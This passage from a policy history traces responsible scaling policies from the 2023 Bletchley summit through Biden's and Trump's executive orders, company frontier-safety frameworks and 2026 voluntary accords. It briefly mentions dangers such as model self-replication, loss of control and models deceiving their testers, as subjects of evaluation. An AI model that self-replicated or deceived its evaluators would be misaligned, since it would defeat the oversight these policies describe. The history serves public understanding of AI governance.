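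His objection applies strongly to Anthropic's policy, which defined its thresholds by what a model could do and gave no acceptable probability of catastrophe. Without such a figure, nobody can tell whether the safeguards for a given level are strong enough. The objection applies less to the British framework, under which each company was to set its own level of unacceptable risk. It is unclear whether anyone in 2023 could have estimated such probabilities well enough to use them.

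### Karnofsky and Christiano in defence

Two of the people behind RSPs defended them that autumn. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, wrote that he had spent much of the previous few months helping efforts to get RSPs adopted. Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that he had also been refining the idea and advocating for it. These statements are good evidence that both men worked to spread RSPs while the British list was taking shape. Neither man says in these pieces that he lobbied British officials, although Christiano was on the taskforce's advisory board.

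Karnofsky supported RSPs, but his views were much closer to Soares's than that might suggest. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, and that the world could not realistically be ready if it did. If everyone shared his views, governments would impose a global pause on more capable general systems, on the hardware most useful for training them, and on important improvements in algorithms. The pause would end only when developers could go further with negligible risk of catastrophe.

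He doubted that campaigning for a pause would produce this one. A government might ban large training runs but allow better algorithms and more chips, so progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. A law full of loopholes might also drive out cautious developers and leave the field to reckless ones. He thought a ban on larger training runs passed by the US Congress with broad public support would probably be good, but a poorly enforced executive order that the next president was likely to cancel would be bad. He was not confident of either judgement.

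Like METR, he valued RSPs as a compromise that people with very different views of the danger could accept. Once they agreed that a pause might be necessary, they could revise the conditions for one. He also thought good regulation would be very hard to design, so it was useful for companies to make a first attempt that others could learn from.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum raised two objections. Geoffrey Miller, citing surveys, thought Karnofsky underestimated the public, who might well support a strongly enforced global pause. Ryan Greenblatt replied that people would be less willing to support a hardware pause, because it would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia. Greg Colbourn wondered whether Karnofsky favoured RSPs over an immediate pause because of his conflicts of interest. Karnofsky had again disclosed his family's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of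 his post. The question is fair, since RSPs let Anthropic continue, but Karnofsky's motives don't determine whether his reasons are sound.

Christiano made a stronger claim for RSPs than Karnofsky. He thought that very good, effectively implemented RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, because signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a catastrophe and developers could then manage the danger or pause. He worried more that developers would fail to adopt good policies than that tests would miss the danger. He agreed that a lasting, enforced global pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further, and wrote that voluntary RSPs were no substitute for regulation.

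The comments under his post include first-hand evidence on self-replication, the most distinctive item in the July commitments. A commenter who was very probably Christiano wrote that he had promoted replication as a test because it was likely to be easier for a model than almost anything catastrophic, so it would give an early warning. He was a little nervous that most people would find it "science-fiction-y" as a danger in its own right, and thought the Alignment Research Center (ARC) might have helped make it so prominent. This supports the case that ARC's research put self-replication on official lists, though he was guessing about the effect of his own work.

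### How hard is alignment?

Soares, Karnofsky and Christiano all thought a well-enforced global pause would be safer than continuing. They disagreed about what to do while governments were unwilling to impose one, and much of that disagreement came from different views of alignment.

In a long exchange under Christiano's post, one commenter called his estimate of a tenfold reduction in risk wild, because the commenter thought it fairly unlikely that alignment would be just hard enough for a few extra years to make the difference. After some argument, the commenter raised his own estimate of what strong regulation could achieve, but only to about a 1.25-fold reduction. A 50% risk would fall to 5% by Christiano's estimate and to 40% by the commenter's.

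Christiano replied that a pause would last much longer than a few years if alignment proved extremely difficult. He thought that if safety concerns halted a $10 trillion industry, people would put perhaps a thousand times more effort into the problem than in a careless world. Even if they failed to solve it, he thought there was a roughly 50% chance they could hold off for many years, until new technologies or institutions changed the situation. The commenter first thought a thousandfold increase in effort would remove about 5% of the risk, but later said 20% seemed reasonable.

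They also disagreed about how good the tests had to be. Christiano thought it was enough for a standard to identify more than 90% of unsafe systems as unsafe. The commenter thought 90% was too low, and that a stricter standard would mean a longer pause, which would be harder to maintain. Soares doubted that companies or regulators could evaluate progress on alignment at all. If he was right, they would have no reliable way to decide when to end a conditional pause.

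Christiano's estimate of a tenfold reduction assumed international coordination, with export controls on countries that refused to join, although he thought this would take significantly less political will than an immediate global moratorium. It therefore cannot be used to judge the policies that existed in October 2023, when one company had a voluntary RSP and the British list imposed no commitments. He claimed less for first steps such as Anthropic's policy, which he thought reduced risk by making protective measures more urgent and a pause more likely if the company could not put them in place quickly.

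### Would voluntary limits help or delay the law?

Critics feared that politicians would hear the phrase "responsible scaling" and conclude that companies had the danger under control. Karnofsky took this concern seriously. He argued that politicians would treat the companies' standards as a minimum if they strongly supported strict rules, and that if they did not, having conditional pauses in industry standards would be a great benefit. He expected laws to be necessary and stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. This was a change of emphasis from February, when he had advised governments not to commit to particular regulations yet.

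His two cases leave out a third, in which politicians are undecided and a plausible promise from industry is just enough to persuade them to wait. Britain, the obvious test, does not settle the question. The government had called regulation of foundation models premature in March 2023, six months before the first RSP, so RSPs cannot have caused its reluctance, though they might have prolonged it.

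Some critics cared more about candour and thought people who privately wanted a pause should say so, because politicians would never consider one without knowing that experts thought it the ideal solution. One commenter under Christiano's post feared that this demand would become a purity test, and compared it to asking climate scientists to endorse the end of capitalism. Another replied that stating what would solve a problem is different from recommending it as policy. Karnofsky and Christiano had stated their preference openly, but the British list on which officials had consulted Christiano's group contained no hint of it.

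### The objection from civil society

Trade unions, human rights groups and other campaigners made a different complaint in an open letter to Rishi Sunak just before the summit. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed the letter, which said the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The signatories wanted the government to address existing harms, such as algorithms that sack workers or mark down loan applicants because of their postcode, and objected to the influence of the companies that built the systems under discussion.

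Their objection applies to conditional scaling as well as to the guest list. Anthropic's thresholds concerned only catastrophes, so a model that discriminated against millions of job applicants would never have triggered them. The British framework could in principle cover smaller harms, but companies would choose which ones. Neither Soares's panel of actuaries nor Christiano's better tests would help, because both were meant to prevent catastrophe. Better laws on employment, privacy and discrimination would help, and they would apply whether or not a frontier model was dangerous.

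The summit gave some attention to present harms. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summary of the first day's discussions, covers eight roundtables, four of them about risks. Three of these dealt with misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, dealt with effects on society, and its participants concluded that current frontier AI posed an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They wanted governments to apply existing laws more clearly and include a wide range of citizens in decisions. The campaigners were therefore right about the balance of the programme, though some participants shared their concerns.

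### What the summit adopted

On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, including through failures of alignment, and agreed to study the risks together. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the Declaration placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on those developing frontier AI. But the signatories set no thresholds and announced no specific programmes, and Quartz reported that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals.

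The second day involved fewer countries, without China, and produced a more practical result. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, lists ten governments, the European Union and ten companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models before and after release, especially for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They planned to build their own expertise, share results when this was safe and work towards common standards. Britain's new AI Safety Institute would be ready to test the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

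This went further on outside testing than the July commitments had, but the statement is weaker than the government's account of it. In his summary of the summit, the UK government's chair reported that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" before release. In the statement, they only recognised the importance of working together on tests. It contains no promise from any company to hand over a model by a certain date, give testers a particular kind of access or wait for their results, and it does not cover what should happen if a model fails.

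Donelan chaired the roundtable on scaling policies. Participants disagreed about how far companies should aim to scale and whether scaling was inevitable, but thought companies were making significant progress on their policies. They wanted improvements "in months, not years". They also agreed that company policies were only a baseline and could not replace government standards and regulation, as Karnofsky and Christiano had argued. That day Dario Amodei presented Anthropic's policy to the summit, and in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* he described RSPs as a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it.

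Other participants came closer to the critics' position. At the roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, participants thought it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some aspects of frontier development while safety research continued. They added that governments would have to stop bad actors from evading such measures, and that current models posed no existential risk. At the scientists' roundtable, participants wanted the burden of proof on safety to remain with the companies selling AI, as Miotti and Wasil had demanded. The roundtable for national policymakers had licensing on its agenda, but its published summary records no position on it.

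The government published these chairs' summaries with a note that they were not British policy. The commentary *On the UK Summit* counted the companies' safety policies among the summit's substantive gains, because outsiders could now compare them and push for better ones. Participants put off the more ambitious measures they had raised and agreed to return to them at later summits in South Korea and France.

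## What became of the promises, October 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023, three days after the British government published its nine processes, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It legally required two proposed measures that the companies had left out of their July promises. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. Since then the moderates' proposals have survived mostly in companies' own policies, and more recently in a few state and European rules.

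### The executive order

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law about industry and national defence, to require reports from the developers of powerful general models. According to the Federal Register (2023), the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition.

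A developer above the threshold had to tell the government what it was training or planned to train, who held the weights, and how it protected them and the training process. It also had to report its red-teaming results. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, these were the results of any tests the company had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and "self-replication or propagation".

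Anyone who owned or was acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre had to report its location and computing power. At that speed a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days, so officials would know where somebody could train a reportable model quickly. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

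The July commitments had included neither notice to the government nor any tracking of hardware. Muehlhauser had wanted to track chips and Biden's order covered only the clusters built from them, but the purpose was the same. The order did less on other proposals. A company had to describe its security but did not have to meet a minimum standard. Before the NIST guidance came out, a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report on it. The order included neither a licence nor a pause, so no official could stop a training run after reading about it.

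The executive order's connection to the July 2023 commitments is well documented. The White House had called the commitments a bridge to government action and said in September that it was preparing an order. Politico credited Bruce Reed, who ran the July talks, with the order too, and self-replication appears in both the commitments and the order.

### RAND's part in the order

Alstott, the RAND scientist who had circulated a licensing proposal in April, testified to a Senate subcommittee about six weeks before Biden signed the executive order on AI. His testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), recommended six measures. Three concerned frontier models and the computers that train them, and the others concerned information-sharing and gene synthesis.

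| Alstott's recommendation, 19 September 2023 | Nearest duty in the order, 30 October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips | Report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second |
| Identify customers who run very large computations | Cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs |
| Require security for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations describe their security |
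| Independent assessment before training, during it and before release, with unsafe models held back | Developers report the results of red teaming |

The shared figure of 10²⁶ is the strongest match, because a drafter could just as easily have chosen 10²⁵. Alstott described it as several times larger than any AI system made before. The threshold left out every existing model, as the scope clause in the July commitments had, but a company could at least calculate whether its next model was covered. The match does not show who had the number first. If RAND was already helping with the order in September, Alstott may have taken the figure from the draft.

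Evidence that RAND helped draft the order comes mainly from a hostile source, a September 2024 letter from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asking RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, what RAND had done. The letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), draws on a Politico article of December 2023. In Cruz's account, Matheny had openly admitted that RAND helped with the order, while a RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico had reported a larger role, in which RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and his colleagues supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting duties.

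Cruz had a political purpose. He presented the order as a plan to control speech and wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. But his account of the drafting rests on Politico's reporting, and RAND disputed only how much it had contributed. RAND's role therefore has the strongest grade of evidence, as does CLTR's part in the British list. The Daily Beast, in an equally hostile commentary, had to correct its wording on who drafted the order, and now says that RAND helped to "consult and guide" it.

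Cruz exaggerated when he claimed that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted an independent assessment of each frontier model, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and he thought the government could hold back a model that failed. The order's reporting duties include neither. The White House left out the part of his plan closest to a licence, even though a supporter of licensing helped draft the order.

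Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a $10.5 million gift from Open Philanthropy to RAND in October 2023, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Muehlhauser, who had proposed cluster reporting and model licences in April, recommended the gift. RAND helped write cluster reporting into the order, but the gift probably paid for none of that drafting, since it came in the month Biden signed the order, and Matheny allocated it to a training programme, RAND's graduate school, research on China and a research fund for policymakers. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants that year are a likelier source of support for the drafting, but nobody has shown that its staff asked for any particular clause.

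### An unfinished rule and a revocation

In September 2024, after a pilot survey reported by FedScoop, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reporting duty quarterly. Developers and owners of large clusters would report each quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). This would have given officials the regular, standardised advance notice of large runs that Schuett and colleagues' respondents had favoured.

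Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and The White House (2025) notified Congress that March. The revocation ended the compulsory version of the proposals, but the voluntary commitments of 2023 remained in place because they did not need a president to maintain them.

### Seoul and the spread of thresholds

The British idea of responsible capability scaling lasted longer. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the successor to Bletchley, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish policies setting out how they would test for severe risks, what thresholds they would set, and how they would respond. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Only Anthropic had such a policy in October 2023, but by the Seoul summit companies that had resisted the idea, including Meta, were promising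 to write one.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. In December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, up from the three it had compared in August 2024, and recorded which elements each policy contained. At least eight of the companies had therefore not published a policy.

| Element | Policies containing it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
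| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Set times for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The more an element could hurt a company's business, the fewer policies contain it. Every company could promise some accountability, but Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI gave no conditions for halting development. Meta, which had offered the British government no thresholds in 2023, now wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached Meta's critical threshold if it could not reduce the danger.

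The thresholds are still hard for outsiders to check. In 2023 Anthropic had no testable definition of dangerous biological help. Two years later its threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction, which leaves the company to decide what counts as significant. Microsoft said it preferred qualitative thresholds because they were flexible, and METR found that only xAI and Magic relied heavily on numbers. OpenAI did fix one gap in the British framework by measuring a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so the company cannot excuse a dangerous model because a rival's is just as helpful.

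The policies also cover different dangers from the 2023 texts. Self-replication was the most distinctive item in the July commitments and one of Anthropic's first thresholds, but by December 2025 METR listed only Magic's policy as covering it by name. Others had broader headings such as loss of control. Automated AI research had by then become one of the three most common threats in the policies. Shevlane and colleagues had listed it as a dangerous capability in May 2023, so the companies moved closer to the researchers on a threat that neither government had included in its 2023 text.

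METR wrote that it had introduced the concept of these policies in 2023. METR has a stake in that claim, but Anthropic credited the same group at the time. The Seoul promise also came out of the same series of summits as the British list, so its origin in the 2023 work is among the best documented in this history.

### Scoring the White House promises

Nobody had set up a way to check whether companies kept the July commitments, so academics eventually did it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House wording. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed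 on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September.

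The companies scored lowest on weight security. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of cybersecurity around the model weights, limits on staff access and a programme to detect insider threats. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, showed none of these. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each showed two, and only Anthropic described an insider threat programme. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits their other results. If the remaining two companies, Amazon and Google, showed one measure each, the total is 8 of 48 possible points, or 16.7%.

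A low score here does not prove that weights were poorly protected, because companies have good reason to keep their defences secret, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged, and several signatories mostly build products on other companies' models. But each of the three indicators was publicly met by at least one company, so the others could probably have published something without making theft easier. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had both made security central to their proposals, yet eighteen months after the first promises, outsiders still could not tell whether most signatories had acted on the promise to protect weights.

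Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published red teaming that covered every danger in the commitment. They were also the only ones to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements covered major new models before and after release but did not require anyone to publish the results. The agreements went further than the July 2023 commitment to testing by "independent domain experts" and were much closer to what Shevlane and colleagues had proposed. Most signatories had no similar agreement.

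The high scores need to be read as carefully as the low ones. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated content, partly because those that made no sound or image models received full marks by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. Every company received credit for joining a forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks.

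Wang and colleagues assessed each company's leading model at the end of 2024, but five of the July commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier. A company could therefore score badly for a model it had never promised to test. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because there is no comparable score from before July 2023. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first signatories did better because the promises already suited the way they worked.

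### What the companies told the Brennan Center

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked the signatories for written statements on each numbered commitment. Amazon replied twelve days after the deadline with a general account of responsible AI (Schrantz 2025). The reply described work with other companies to test for deception by models, a danger that the July 2023 commitments had left out. On security, it explained how Amazon protected its customers' data but did not mention the company's own model weights.

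Google responded to each commitment in turn. It wrote that its models were developed and stored on its own infrastructure, under a security framework it had designed, and that it had helped found an industry coalition on AI security. It did not describe a programme to detect insider threats, though the companies had specifically promised one. Google had signed the Seoul pledge, which it listed under information-sharing and said "builds on previous agreements from the Bletchley Summit".

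In these replies the companies describe themselves, and there is nothing to check their descriptions against. The replies do show that at least two large companies still acknowledged the July promises as theirs in January 2025. Google did so three days before Trump revoked Biden's order, and Amazon did so eight days after.

### From promises to law

Capability thresholds became a legal matter in 2025 through the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the binding EU AI Act. In the passage that METR quotes, signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers for each serious danger, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. This last requirement resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the tests for its next safety level before training a model at the current one, since both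 make a company decide what it will treat as dangerous before its models reach that point.

California's SB 53, also passed in 2025, goes further in one respect. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for their frontier models, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. In October 2023 the British government had presented thresholds and incident reports only as options.

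But the developer still writes the framework. If it finds a promise inconvenient, it can publish a new version without that promise and comply with the new version. California has made the second half of Karnofsky's 2023 sentence law, so a company must do what it said it would do, but the company still fills in both blanks in the sentence.

Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to obtain a licence before training a model. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register from November 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News and Mondaq reported in 2026. Registering a company is weaker than registering each large training run, an idea that Schuett and colleagues had tested in their survey. Illinois adopted an audit law in July 2026. Muehlhauser had asked for audits, but the July 2023 commitments had reduced them to consultation with experts.

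The evidence linking these laws to 2023 is stronger for the European and Californian rules than for those of New York and Illinois. A published framework with capability thresholds is a distinctive idea with a known source, and METR presents the European and Californian rules beside the company policies that grew out of it. It is reasonable to infer that legislators took the idea from those policies. For New York and Illinois, the main evidence is similarity of subject, which counts for little because registers and audits are common tools of regulation.

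### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic went further than the British government by promising to stop training whenever it lacked the safeguards for the next level of danger. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version relies on published roadmaps for safety work and regular risk reports, according to Anthropic's page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

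The reasoning behind the change predates the policy. Karnofsky's 2022 argument about careless developers and METR's exception for reckless competitors both used similar reasoning. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, but the new version allows one under ordinary competition. The leading companies have rarely been far ahead of one another, so the condition for a pause may seldom be met.

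Anthropic changed its promise to pause without needing any regulator's agreement, as Miotti and Wasil had predicted when they objected that nobody outside a company could enforce a voluntary pause. Seven other companies also had conditions for halting development in METR's December 2025 count, so the publication Transformer's headline, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), is too sweeping. But Anthropic had written the first of these policies and had long been the model for the rest, so its retreat weakens the moderates' expectation that careful companies would set a standard others felt obliged to match.

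The change counts against the hope that voluntary pauses could provide most of the protection until binding rules existed. It does not show that conditional pauses were a bad idea. Karnofsky and Christiano had both thought that voluntary policies would need laws behind them, and Anthropic's reason for retreating, that a company cannot bear the burden alone, is an argument for rules that bind its competitors too.

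### Washington returns to voluntary measures

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials were to devise a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as covered. Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

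This plan keeps several of the 2023 proposals, including a threshold for a dangerous capability, outside testing before release and early notice to the government, but applies them only to cyber-attacks and to companies that volunteer. The two 2023 texts did not mention licensing, whereas Trump's order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

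The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, or if 30 days was too short to find the dangers. It also saw a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against attack. It noted some similar tasks in Biden's order, though the similarity doesn't prove that officials copied them. In the same briefing, it mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Such an order has nearly the same effect as withdrawing a licence, although the government had just ruled out licences.

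In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for third-party evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Outside evaluators with real access were the second of the twelve proposals. Amodei's call for coordination revived the twelfth, which both 2023 texts had reduced to shared standards and information.

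How much an embedded evaluator can achieve depends on the terms of access that the British government listed in 2023, such as permission to fine-tune the model. Amodei had presented Anthropic's scaling policy at Bletchley, and his company had answered the British questions on outside testing, so he knew the earlier discussion well. A connection is therefore likely, though the idea of outside testing had been widely shared for three years.

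On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit.

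Four of the six companies had also signed the July 2023 commitments, and Nvidia had joined that September. The accord is stronger than the earlier text on one point, since an external auditor has a more definite job than experts a company may consult as it likes. The auditor's title matters less than whether it can judge a model's danger or only check that the company followed its own procedures, and the same doubt applied to the audits on the British list. The July commitments were more specific about the dangers, naming weapons, hacking and self-replication as subjects for testing, while the reported terms of the accord concern how a company governs itself.

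The strongest link between the 2023 commitments and the accord is the companies that signed both. Safety researchers and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had called for outside audits before either text existed, so the accord's provision for an auditor is poor evidence of who influenced it. The accord's form is easier to trace, because for the second time in a little over three years, the leading American developers stood beside a president and promised to check their own work, and again no one could compel them to do it.
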